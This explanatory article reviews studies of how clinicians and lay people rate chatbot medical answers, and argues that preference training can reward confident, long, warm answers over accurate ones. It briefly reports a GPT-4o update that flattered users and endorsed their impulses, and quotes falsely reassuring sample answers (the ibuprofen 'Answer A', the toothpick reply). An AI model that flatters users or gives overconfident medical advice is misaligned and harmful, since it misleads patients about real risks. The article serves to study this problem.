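# Why people prefer confident, complete-sounding answers to medical, legal and financial questions, and what that preference teaches AI models

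## What is rated, who rates it and how ratings train a model

Many people now ask chatbots medical, legal and financial questions. Chatbots run on large language models, which learn to generate text by training on vast amounts of it. In June 2026 the American health research organisation KFF (2026) reported that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier. Developers shape the answers these people get partly by showing someone two candidate answers and recording which one that person picks. People who make these choices, or who score single answers, are called raters. Those with professional training in the subject of the question are expert raters, and the rest are lay raters. Because the choices help train the model, it can learn to produce whatever regularly sways raters, including qualities that have little to do with accuracy.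 Professional questions are a hard case because lay raters often cannot check an answer's claims.

An invented example shows the difficulty. Someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, has a sore back and wants to know whether they can take ibuprofen. Here are two answers.

> Answer A: Yes, ibuprofen is safe with your blood pressure tablets. Back pain is miserable, and you're right to want to do something about it. Take 400 mg with food up to three times a day, keep moving, and put a heat pack on the sore spot for twenty minutes at a time. Most people feel much better within a couple of weeks, and you will too.

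> Answer B: It depends on your kidneys and your other medicines. Ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, taken with lisinopril, can harm the kidneys in some people. Paracetamol is usually a safer first choice. Check with a pharmacist before you take ibuprofen.

Most readers would probably find A nicer to receive, but it is the worse answer because it is less accurate. Its first sentence is false for many people who might ask. The answers also differ in assertiveness, which is how certain an answer sounds, whatever its accuracy. B opens with a hedge (wording that signals doubt or conditions), while A has none. Completeness is how fully an answer seems to cover the question. A looks complete because it deals with the dose, exercise, heat and recovery time, yet it omits the one interaction that matters. A is also longer, at 65 words to B's 40, and warmer, because it offers sympathy and promises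 recovery.

A rater who picks A could be responding to any or all of the last four features, and the choice alone does not show which. It is hard to change one feature while holding the rest constant. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) put a hidden instruction before each request, telling the model to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or with authority. The cautious instruction changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters also judged answers in simple language to be less assertive. The models date from 2023 and the tasks were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, but these features are linked by how language works, and there is little reason to think that newer models differ.

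Asking raters to score each feature separately doesn't fully separate their judgments. Hosking and colleagues included answers that the same model had written to a different request. Raters rightly marked these down for relevance, but also for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the request. The researchers suspect that raters form a quick overall impression that affects every score.

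Comparisons between a chatbot and a human adviser involve even more differences at once. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a charity donation with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant. The chatbot wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, while the human advisers wrote 64.5. The chatbot also gave reasons for its recommendations far more often, and it affirmed what the person was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Any of these differences could explain the chatbot's higher ratings.

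### Liking, trust, willingness to act and behaviour

Studies also differ in what they ask of raters. Liking means finding an answer good or pleasing. Trust is an attitude of readiness to depend on an adviser when the outcome is uncertain. Willingness to act is a stated intention, and behaviour is what the person then does. Someone could like an answer without trusting it, or trust it without acting on it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI help, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust from reliance, which they use to mean observable behaviour. They argue that more trust does not necessarily bring more reliance, and that a person may also rely on a system they do not much trust.

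A single survey can produce different figures for satisfaction, trust and later behavior. In KFF's March poll (2026) of people who had used AI for physical health advice, about 92% were at least somewhat satisfied, though only 19% were very satisfied; 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount for reliable health information; and 58% later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The wording of the question also matters. In a Gallup poll that PBS reported, only about a third of recent users trusted the accuracy of AI health information, but respondents could also say that they neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 33% did.

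Behaviour is the hardest of the four to observe, and many studies instead ask people about it afterwards. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 UK residents talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, about health, careers or relationships. Participants said straight after the chat whether they intended to follow the advice, and two to three weeks later they reported whether they had. In the later survey, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about hobbies, which suggests that the advice itself accounts for about 16 percentage points.

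When researchers have measured behaviour directly, it has sometimes differed from stated opinion. Participants in the donation experiment decided how to split a £97 lottery prize, with real money for the winner. They found the chatbot much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet they gave £25.80 on average after talking to it, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, differences that chance could explain. This is weaker evidence against an effect of trust than it looks, because when the chatbot and the human advisers named a sum, they named almost the same one (about £36). Trusting one adviser more therefore gave people little reason to donate differently.

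In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that chatbots did change people's answers. Participants answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed some of them with a chatbot, and could then change their answers. Among those who never learned the correct answers, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong option persuaded participants 48% of the time, and one that always argued for the right option persuaded them 38% of the time. The paper's summary calls these success rates "trust", although the researchers asked about trust separately in a closing survey, so a reader comparing studies has to check what each one measured.

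### Putting numbers on confidence and preference

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 medical questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. It is well calibrated if 90 answers are right and overconfident by 20 percentage points if only 70 are. A second chatbot that gets the same 70 right but states 70% confidence each time is just as accurate and is also calibrated, so its users know to expect about three wrong answers in ten. A chatbot can also be underconfident. B's "it depends" would be too cautious if nearly everyone who takes lisinopril could safely take ibuprofen. Most answers don't include a percentage, so readers have to judge confidence from the wording. "Ibuprofen is safe" implies near certainty.

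Calibration can only be measured across many answers, but a rater usually sees two. The rater can't tell from those two alone how often answers that sound as certain turn out to be right, so even a careful rater may prefer the more certain answer and miss any overconfidence.

Two statistics measure how strong a preference is. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If raters give answer A an average of 5.5 out of 7 for trustworthiness and answer B an average of 5.0, and the standard deviation is 1, then d is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The trust gap between chatbot and human advisers in the donation experiment had a d of 0.92. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer an answer, or answers with a given feature, so 50% means no preference.

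An effect size (d) can be roughly converted to a win rate. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both answers, the chance that a random score for A beats a random score for B is the area under the standard normal curve up to d/√2. A d of 0.2 then corresponds to a win rate of about 56%, 0.5 to 64%, 0.8 to 71% and 0.92 to 74%. Even with a "large" effect, the lower-rated answer wins more than a quarter of comparisons. The conversion assumes that different people score the two answers. When one person sees both side by side, a small but consistent difference can produce a more lopsided win rate.

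Some later figures are changes in win rate. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, calculate how the predicted win rate changes when one answer has a feature and the other lacks it, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, they found a shift of 19 points in favour of answers with headings, lists and bold type. This is the difference between the first answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature and when the second answer has it instead. In an otherwise even match, the formatted answer would therefore win about 60% of the time, not 69%.

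### How choices become training

Preference training adjusts a language model so that its answers score higher with raters, or with a model that stands in for them. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps in its standard version.

1. The developer gives the language model a question and samples two or more answers. The model chooses each word partly by chance, so one model could produce both A and B.
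2. A rater picks the better answer. The developer stores the question, the answers and the choice, and a collection of such records is preference data.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives any answer a single score, and a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, ties the gap between two scores to the chance that a rater prefers one answer to the other.
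4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model usually holds this process in check.

When raters choose A over B, the second step doesn't record why. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a reward model then reduces helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the rater's own psychology and culture, to one number. The chosen answer may also be wrong, since, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it is only better than the alternative shown. If both answers had wrongly called ibuprofen safe, raters would still have chosen one of them.

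The four steps go back to InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern around the time of ChatGPT's release. Lambert reports that OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train its reward model and 31,000 for the final step. Direct preference optimisation, a later variant listed in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), drops the reward model and trains on the choices themselves. Leading models now go through many rounds of training, and for mathematics and similar tasks developers can reward answers that a program has checked. Human preference matters most where no such check exists. The ibuprofen question falls between the two, because the drug interaction is a matter of fact, but how much to explain, and in what tone, is a matter of judgement.

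### Who the raters are

Much of the published research relies on crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online. Hosking and colleagues, for instance, recruited native English speakers with perfect approval records through the website Prolific. Lambert writes that professional workforces, usually hired through specialist vendors, produce the data for the most popular commercial models, and that a small contract costs around $500,000. Developers and researchers also hire licensed professionals. For the UK advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues recruited clinicians, occupational coaches and family counsellors through a commercial partner to grade safe and harmful answers. The team then trained a small model on those grades and used it to screen every message in the trial.

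Other models also rate answers, and nobody outside the companies knows how much the latest systems rely on human ratings and how much on machine ratings. Users rate replies too, when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two replies. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI described an update to GPT-4o that had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together caused the problem, and that user feedback, which can favour agreeable answers, had probably amplified it.

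Preferences vary among raters. Movva and colleagues found that Reddit users favour jokes and informal language, which the paid annotators behind two other datasets mark down. Some raters are also less consistent than others. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from safety data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

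This leaves two questions about medical, legal and financial answers. The first is how strongly experts and lay raters prefer answers like A, and how much of that preference remains when A is wrong. The second is whether training on these choices makes a model sound surer than its accuracy warrants. A strong preference would not settle the second question, because raters also reward correct answers, developers mix in other signals, and the last training step can amplify a slight preference or leave it as small as it was.

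## How clinicians rate chatbot and physician answers

Doctors should be harder to sway than most raters, because they can check an answer like A against what they know. The best-known test of this is *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, by Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers drew 195 exchanges at random from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers answer the public's medical questions. Each exchange paired a question with a reply from a physician whose credentials the moderators had verified. The researchers then put the same questions to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time. Three licensed health professionals, from a team of five, read each question with both answers, without knowing who had written which. They picked the better answer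 and scored both from 1 to 5 for quality of information and for empathy.

Clinicians preferred ChatGPT's answer to the physician's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. ChatGPT's answers averaged 4.13 for quality, just above "good", while the physicians' averaged 3.26, just above "acceptable". The gap was wider for empathy, where ChatGPT averaged 3.65 and the physicians 2.15. About 27% of the physicians' answers fell below "acceptable" for quality, compared with under 3% of ChatGPT's.

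ChatGPT's answers were also about four times as long, averaging 211 words to the physicians' 52. The preference for ChatGPT fell to 71.4% when the physician's reply was longer than the median, and to 62.0% when it was in the longest quarter. By the rough conversion given earlier, d fell from about 1.1 to about 0.4. Much of the preference was therefore associated with the physicians' short replies, though a physician who writes more probably also explains more, so length alone may not be the cause. The comparison also doesn't fully control for length, because the longest quarter of physicians' replies starts at about 62 words, while three quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 168.

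In one of the six exchanges that Ayers and colleagues summarize, a person had swallowed a toothpick. The physician briefly replied that many people swallow such things without trouble and advised going to an emergency room if a stomach ache developed. ChatGPT also advised seeking care for symptoms, but added that without any it was "safe to assume that the toothpick has passed". This was overconfident, because a toothpick can stay in the gut without symptoms and pierce it later. All three evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer, and they rated its quality 4.67, compared with 3.33 for the physician's.

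The evaluators sometimes preferred the answer they had scored lower for quality. For a question about a head injury, they gave the physician's list of warning signs a slightly higher quality score than ChatGPT's answer (4.67 to 4.33), yet all three preferred ChatGPT's answer, which scored twice as high for empathy. For a question about a lingering cough, ChatGPT scored higher on both quality and empathy, but two of the three evaluators preferred the physician's answer. The physician had suggested a decongestant and an inhaler trial for possible asthma, while ChatGPT had mostly recommended fluids, a humidifier and over-the-counter medicine.

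### Objections to the Reddit study

In *ChatGPT vs Physician Message Responses*, JournalFeed's reviewer objected that the evaluators in Ayers and colleagues' study were also its coauthors, which invites bias even when they don't know who wrote each answer, and that Reddit exchanges may not resemble the messages patients send to their own doctors. Ayers and colleagues concede both points. They add that the evaluators may have mistaken length for empathy, and that nobody assessed the answers separately for accuracy or invented facts, though the evaluators were supposed to consider accuracy as part of quality.

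The objection about co-authors has weakened. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports that members of the public with no stake in the paper reached the same verdict on this kind of answer, and Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, cite a pooled analysis of 13 studies that also favoured AI on perceived empathy. Newer models have also been rated above physicians. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as physicians' on ten qualities. On nine of them, at least 45% of the ratings for the physicians' replies were negative. More than 90% of Gemini's ratings were positive on nine qualities, and more than 90% of GPT-5's were positive on seven. Recognising uncertainty was one of the three on which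 GPT-5 did not reach that level.

Clinicians other than Reddit volunteers also write briefly. For *WHBench* (2026), a test of women's health questions, surgeons, nurses and other specialists wrote reference answers that averaged 94 words, while typical chatbot answers are 200 to 500 words long. Many clinicians seem to write briefly when a question has a clear answer. Raters who reward length will therefore tend to mark down clinicians' normal style as well as hurried forum replies.

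The lack of an accuracy check is a harder objection to answer. If the evaluators overlooked errors in ChatGPT's longer answers, the 78.6% would include some preference for confident mistakes, and readers could not tell from the data.

### Drug questions from other doctors

One later study, *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), did ask its raters about errors. It used 70 consecutive questions from 2023 that doctors had sent to a medicines information service at Hannover Medical School in Germany, where physicians and pharmacists write the answers and a senior physician approves each one. Three physicians compared the service's answers with ChatGPT's, again running on GPT-3.5. The lengths were similar to those in the Reddit study, with a median of 77 words for the service and 186 for ChatGPT, but this time the raters preferred the human answers, in 69,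 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. Their median score for the quality of ChatGPT's information was 2 out of 5, or "poor", while the service's was 5.

Some of ChatGPT's mistakes were glaring. It described tazobactam, part of an antibiotic combination, as a sedative and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. Its worst failings were omissions. For instance, one reply did not mention that taking potassium with ramipril, a close relative of the lisinopril in the earlier example, can make potassium build up in the blood.

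The raters were again among the paper's authors. They recognised ChatGPT's answer in 209 of 210 judgments, so the blinding failed, and they may have marked its answers down because they knew the source. The questions were in German, which probably put the model at a disadvantage. Other research on this kind of question has found a different result. Krichevsky and colleagues cite a Danish study in which raters found GPT-4's answers to clinicians' medication questions at least as good as the physicians' in 48 of 49 cases, though those raters were neither blinded nor independent.

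Still, the two studies used the same generation of ChatGPT, and its answers were longer than the human ones by a similar margin in both, so neither the model nor the length can explain why the studies disagree. The Hannover questions were harder, nearly all concerned a particular patient, and a team had spent between 30 minutes and two hours on each human answer. On general questions, a chatbot's advantage may be partly deserved, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole 78.6% to a bias towards style. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, the researchers chose questions that a chatbot could be expected to answer, and the chatbots outscored experts on accuracy as well as completeness, with fewer misleading or harmful answers.

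### Advice columns by mental health experts

If the Reddit physicians were rated lower because their answers were short, experts who write longer answers should do better. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) took readers' questions from a mental health column in the Swedish newspaper Dagens Nyheter. The experts' published answers had a median length of 834 words. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty earlier columns to draw on, had it answer six questions in the style of a professional psychologist, and removed signs of AI writing such as bullet points. Forty psychologists and three psychotherapists then rated pairs of answers without being told who had written them.

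The AI's advice scored higher on emotional empathy, the ability to share the reader's feelings, averaging 3.45 against the experts' 3.05 on a five-point scale. The odds ratio was 1.79, meaning that the odds of the AI's answer scoring above any given point on the scale were 1.79 times the odds for the expert's. On scientific quality the AI averaged 3.46 and the experts 3.21, a difference that chance could explain. This is weak evidence that the two were equal, because the estimated odds ratio was 1.53 in the AI's favour and, by the researchers' own calculation, the study could detect only ratios of about 1.6 or more. They had planned for at least 64 raters but stopped at 43 for lack of time and money.

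The clinicians could not tell the sources apart. They guessed correctly 45% of the time, no better than a coin toss, but their guesses went closely with their ratings. Advice they took to be an expert's averaged 4.12 for emotional empathy, and advice they took to be AI averaged 2.42. In 93.55% of cases they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. (The paper's abstract gives this as a share of participants, but no whole number out of 43 comes to 93.55%, so it is probably a share of comparisons.)

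Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts, and it may be one. But the clinicians were guessing who wrote each answer, and some may have assumed an expert wrote an answer because they already liked it. Only an experiment that labels the answers at random can separate the two explanations. The study does show that trained clinicians rated the AI's answers as equal to or better than the human answers, even when the human answers were long, and that they could not reliably tell which they were reading.

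### Clinicians choosing between chatbots

More recent evidence mostly compares chatbots with one another. MedArena works like LMArena but admits only clinicians, who ask their own questions and vote between two randomly chosen models. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,571 votes from 357 clinicians, collected between March and November 2025. Newer models have since overtaken the 12 it compared.

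Only 153 of the votes came with a written reason. About a third of those reasons praised depth and detail, about a fifth cited accuracy, and about a tenth mentioned references. According to the paper's abstract, clinicians cited both detail and clarity more often than accuracy, while the results section ranks accuracy second, behind detail but ahead of clarity. The shares are rough, since fewer than one voter in ten gave a reason and a small language model sorted the comments into categories. Clinicians who mentioned detail did not necessarily care less about accuracy, because detail may be the only basis for choosing when both answers look right.

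Clinicians' reasons for their votes also depended on the task. For clinical paperwork, such as note templates, 75% of the reasons concerned detail. For messages to patients, 60% concerned presentation and clarity. These priorities are sensible, but a reward model that learned a single preference from all the votes would miss the difference between tasks.

The winning answers were longer, with a median of 4,386 characters compared with 3,804 for the losing answers. After Wu and colleagues controlled for formatting and which model wrote each answer, length no longer predicted the vote, though a modest effect remains possible. Bold text still predicted the vote. If the published coefficients are on the usual log-odds scale, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival would win about 65% of otherwise even contests, while the same difference in bulleted lists would lower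 the figure to about 40%. These separate estimates are shaky because models that use a lot of bold text often use lists too, but formatting does seem to have influenced the clinicians.

The paper concludes that style hardly matters, because the ranking of the models was almost the same before and after the adjustment (a correlation of 0.96). That is a fair conclusion about the leaderboard, but the correlation is weaker evidence about individual votes, which preference training uses. A habit that most of the models share can sway many votes without changing their ranking.

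### Scoring against physicians' criteria

Another approach is to have physicians decide in advance what a good answer contains. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026). A typical conversation has 11 criteria, and each adds or subtracts up to 10 points. For the ibuprofen question, a physician might award 8 points for a warning about the kidneys and deduct 9 for calling the drug safe without conditions. Answer A would then score badly, however kind its tone. A language model checks the answers against the criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, context and following instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

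Physicians' own answers don't score especially well. For *HealthBench Professional*, a harder successor to HealthBench, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) had specialists in the matching field answer every task with unlimited time and web access. The specialists scored 43.7, while GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 and a version of it in OpenAI's product for clinicians scored 59.0, according to Becker's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*. This partly answers the complaint that Ayers and colleagues had compared ChatGPT with volunteers who weren't trying. Becker's points out that OpenAI built the test and sells the winning product, but OpenAI also filled the test with tasks that its own models found difficult, which should have lowered their scores.

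When answers are scored against a list of criteria, a longer answer has more chances to meet them. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, measured the effect of length by asking two models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers to the same Chinese-language cases. Scores rose by 5.8 points out of 100 for every extra 1,000 characters. Asking for detail changed the content as well as the length, so some of the gain may reflect better answers.

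HealthBench Professional corrects for length with a formula given in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). If s is the raw score on a scale from 0 to 1 and ℓ is the length in characters, the adjusted score is s − 0.0000294(ℓ − 2,000). The score of a 2,000-character answer is unchanged, and every 1,000 characters beyond that lowers the score by 2.9 points out of 100. An answer of 4,400 characters, the average for the KMed model, loses about 7 points. The penalty is more than twice as steep for a set of harder examples from the original HealthBench.

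It is hard to know how large such a penalty should be, because short answers can leave out important content. *MDIA* (2026), a report on a system tuned for HealthBench Professional, gives average scores of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000, because the shortest answers left out items in the scoring criteria. The developers then told the system to cut filler but keep doses, thresholds and warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789, and the score went up. Physicians' criteria therefore seem to favour longer answers largely because they include more of the content the physicians asked for. That is a better reason than a lay rater's impression that a long answer must be thorough, though a patient may not need all 11 items.

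Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, examined 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, usually two per case, and found that the physicians split in 22.5% of cases. They judged criteria met 77% of the time. Two people marking criteria as met at random at that rate would split in about 35% of cases, so the physicians agreed more often than chance, but not by a wide margin. They split in 28% of cases where the question was vague or left out context, and in 13% where it was clear. Disagreement was no higher in cases where medicine has no settled answer. Criteria about hedging produced the fewest splits of any group, at 19.2%, so physicians seem to have a comparatively shared sense of when an answer should be cautious.

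### When expertise protects against style

Expertise protects raters from being misled by errors they can recognise, but much less from being swayed by length, formatting and warmth when they see no error. None of these studies gave the same clinicians the same answers under different conditions, so the evidence that each condition matters comes from comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

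Knowledge of the specific subject probably matters most for spotting errors. In the Hannover study, a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years' experience found false statements in 39 of ChatGPT's 70 answers. A resident with one year's experience found them in 32, and a resident with four years' experience found them in 23. The more senior resident preferred the service's answer 68 times, including at least 45 times when he or she had found no false statement in ChatGPT's answer. The resident may have found the service's answers more relevant or recognized the chatbot's style. The three raters agreed almost perfectly on which answer was better but poorly on which answers contained errors.

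Clinicians on MedArena often can't check an answer against their own knowledge, because people tend to ask about what they don't know. A doctor who wants to know how long a patient should take two anti-clotting drugs after a stent is closer to a lay rater on that question than one might expect. The most detailed comments about accuracy came from clinicians who evidently knew the answer already. One recognised a neurofibrillary tangle (a sign of Alzheimer's disease) in an image and rejected the model that had described something else.

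Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians in HealthBench disagreed as often on cases in their own field as on others. But Borgohain and Mariathas had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded, and they describe their test as too weak to rule out an effect of specialty. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, since two physicians outside their field can agree on a wrong answer.

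Clinicians on MedArena took a median of 55 seconds to vote. Two answers of typical length total roughly 1,300 words, which take about five minutes to read, and only around a tenth of votes took that long. Some clinicians may have started reading while the answers were still appearing, and they spent longer than typical LMArena visitors, as Wu and colleagues note. Even so, most of them must have skimmed, and bold text makes skimming easier.

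References help most when they come with a precise question. According to TechTarget, OpenAI reported that physicians rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 test conversations safe and accurate. The same product scored 59 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional. The benchmark over-represents hard cases, so the figures are not directly comparable, but it is also much easier for a response to be rated "safe and accurate" overall than to earn 11 separate points. Specific questions can also draw attention to tone. OpenAI says in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that its physician reviewers identify answers that may sound too confident, and that it turns their feedback into criteria for appropriate caution, among other things.

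Zhao and colleagues broke each expected answer into small criteria and tied every medical claim to a passage in a guideline or other vetted source. Three physicians who had not written the criteria then graded one model's answers. Their agreement averaged 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A rough calculation from the HealthBench figures gives a kappa of about 0.36, though the materials and the method of comparison differ. The three physicians agreed least (0.48 to 0.69) on whether an answer had correctly applied the evidence to the particular patient. Physicians can't look that judgement up in a reference book, and the ibuprofen question also requires it.

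## How patients and the public rate medical answers

Unlike doctors, most people who ask chatbots medical questions can't mark an answer down for an error, because they wouldn't recognise it. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about their health, according to an OpenAI figure in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) tested whether lay readers can tell good answers from bad.

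The researchers took 150 questions with doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site where registered physicians answer the public, and had a version of GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then graded the accuracy of each AI answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". An answer counted as high accuracy if it received no "no" and at most two "maybes", and as low accuracy if most of its grades were "maybe" or worse. Of the AI answers, 56% were high accuracy and 44% were low. The researchers picked 30 high-accuracy AI answers, 30 low-accuracy ones and 30 doctors' answers, and recruited 300 people online for three experiments of 100 people each. Each person read ten questions, each with one answer.

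In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and rated their confidence at nearly 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. In the second, 96 participants imagined they were the patient and rated the answers without knowing the source. The figures below are averages on a five-point scale, except for validity, which was a yes-or-no question.

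| Rating | Doctors' answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | High-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 87% | 95% |
| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.06 | 4.26 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 3.77 | 4.03 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.48 | 4.58 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 3.85 | 4.00 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.42 | 3.66 | 3.56 |
| Would look for more information | 3.94 | 3.88 | 3.65 |

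Participants rated the low-accuracy answers slightly above the doctors' answers for validity, trust and completeness, and said they were slightly more likely to follow them. Chance could explain all four differences, so it is safest to conclude that participants rated the two about equally. They rated the high-accuracy answers clearly above the doctors' for validity, trust and completeness. They also trusted the high-accuracy answers more than the low-accuracy ones, but the difference was small (d of about 0.2, or a win rate of roughly 56%).

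Length can't explain these ratings, because the doctors' answers averaged 47 words and the low-accuracy AI answers 40. It might explain the ratings in Ayers and colleagues' study of Reddit replies. The AI answers weren't always more assertive either. One patient asked whether medical marijuana would interact with lisinopril, another blood pressure drug and a pacemaker. GPT-3 replied that there was no definitive answer and advised talking to a healthcare provider. The doctor began by correcting the patient's account of how pacemakers work and ended with "zero basis to believe healthy". Participants found both kinds of AI answer easier to understand than the doctors' answers, and their ratings may largely reflect that.

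### How low was "low accuracy"?

The doctors' answers were a modest standard for comparison. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* notes that doctors usually volunteer their forum answers to be helpful, and probably weren't trying to be as thorough as possible.

The four physicians who graded the AI's answers knew that an AI had written them. Three of them also graded the doctors' answers, again knowing the source, and gave the AI's answers lower scores for accuracy, completeness and strength. Six other physicians from the same institutions then graded both sets without knowing who had written what, and their scores for the two sets did not differ significantly on any of the three measures. Shekar and colleagues take this as evidence of bias against AI among experts. If they are right, some answers in the low-accuracy group may have been no worse than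 the doctors' answers, in which case lay readers who rated the two equally were not mistaken. The evidence isn't conclusive, because different physicians did the open and blind grading, and each answer got only three grades in each round.

An answer with three "maybes" and a "yes" could also fall into the low-accuracy group, so the group includes doubtful answers as well as wrong ones. The published abstract of MIT Media Lab's *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* refers to "potentially harmful" advice, but the physicians did not grade harm. It also reports that experts, like lay readers, found the AI answers more thorough and accurate than the doctors', but this doesn't match the results of either round of grading.

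In the third experiment, the researchers randomly labeled answers as written by a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels mostly made little difference, but participants trusted high-accuracy AI answers more when these were labeled as a doctor's. The doctor label did not raise trust in low-accuracy answers.

### Newer models, similar readers

The model was text-davinci-002, which is older than ChatGPT. Shekar and colleagues argue that their findings extend to newer models because those can still make up information. Models have improved a great deal since then, so users are much less likely to get an answer as poor as GPT-3's worst, but lay readers' ability to notice a poor answer has probably changed much less.

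*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small test of newer chatbots, supports both points. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of cases for every model, but still saw clear differences between the models. They rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm. The laypeople rated all three favourably and similarly. They found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians had rated them as more accurate and complete, but trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians considered them more accurate. The lay sample, ten people with an average age of about 25, is too small and young to show which pattern is typical.

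Newer chatbots can still give bad answers to leading questions. For an audit in February 2025, researchers asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, nutrition and other subjects, wording the questions to push them towards misinformation. About half the answers were poor, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. Because of that wording, the result is weak evidence of how chatbots perform in ordinary use, and developers have since replaced those models.

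Good ratings also don't guarantee that an answer helps. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. Some used one of three chatbots that are now outdated, and the rest used any source they liked. The researchers concluded that people were better off with online searches or their own judgement.

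### Restrained advice against a prescription

A worse answer sometimes appeals to people because it offers more treatment. Raghunath, Thies and Jain (2026), in *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict*, studied this in India, where doctors often prescribe more than guidelines recommend. With two local physicians, they wrote chat transcripts for three patients: a man with a cold, a toddler with viral diarrhoea and a young woman with tension headaches. Each patient consulted two chatbots, which asked similar questions and reached the same correct diagnosis. One, Verity, followed the guidelines. It recommended rest and fluids for the cold, with paracetamol for any higher fever, and rehydration solution and zinc for the toddler. The other, Max, recommended antibiotics for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and a paracetamol injection for the headaches.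 Because people wrote the transcripts, the result doesn't depend on the age of any particular model.

In July 2024, 100 people at a large campus in Bangalore, where the staff include researchers, cooks and drivers, chose which of two chatbots' advice they would accept in each of three cases, without seeing the chatbots' names. Max was chosen at least twice by 54% of them. Chance could explain that result, so the paper's summary overstates it by saying that a majority rejected the guideline advice, which came from Verity. Preferences differed sharply by education. Among participants with at least a bachelor's degree, 64% preferred Verity, compared with 28% of those whose schooling had ended by grade 12 (d = 0.78). Education may not be the cause, since it also tends to go with income and with the kind of medical care people are used to.

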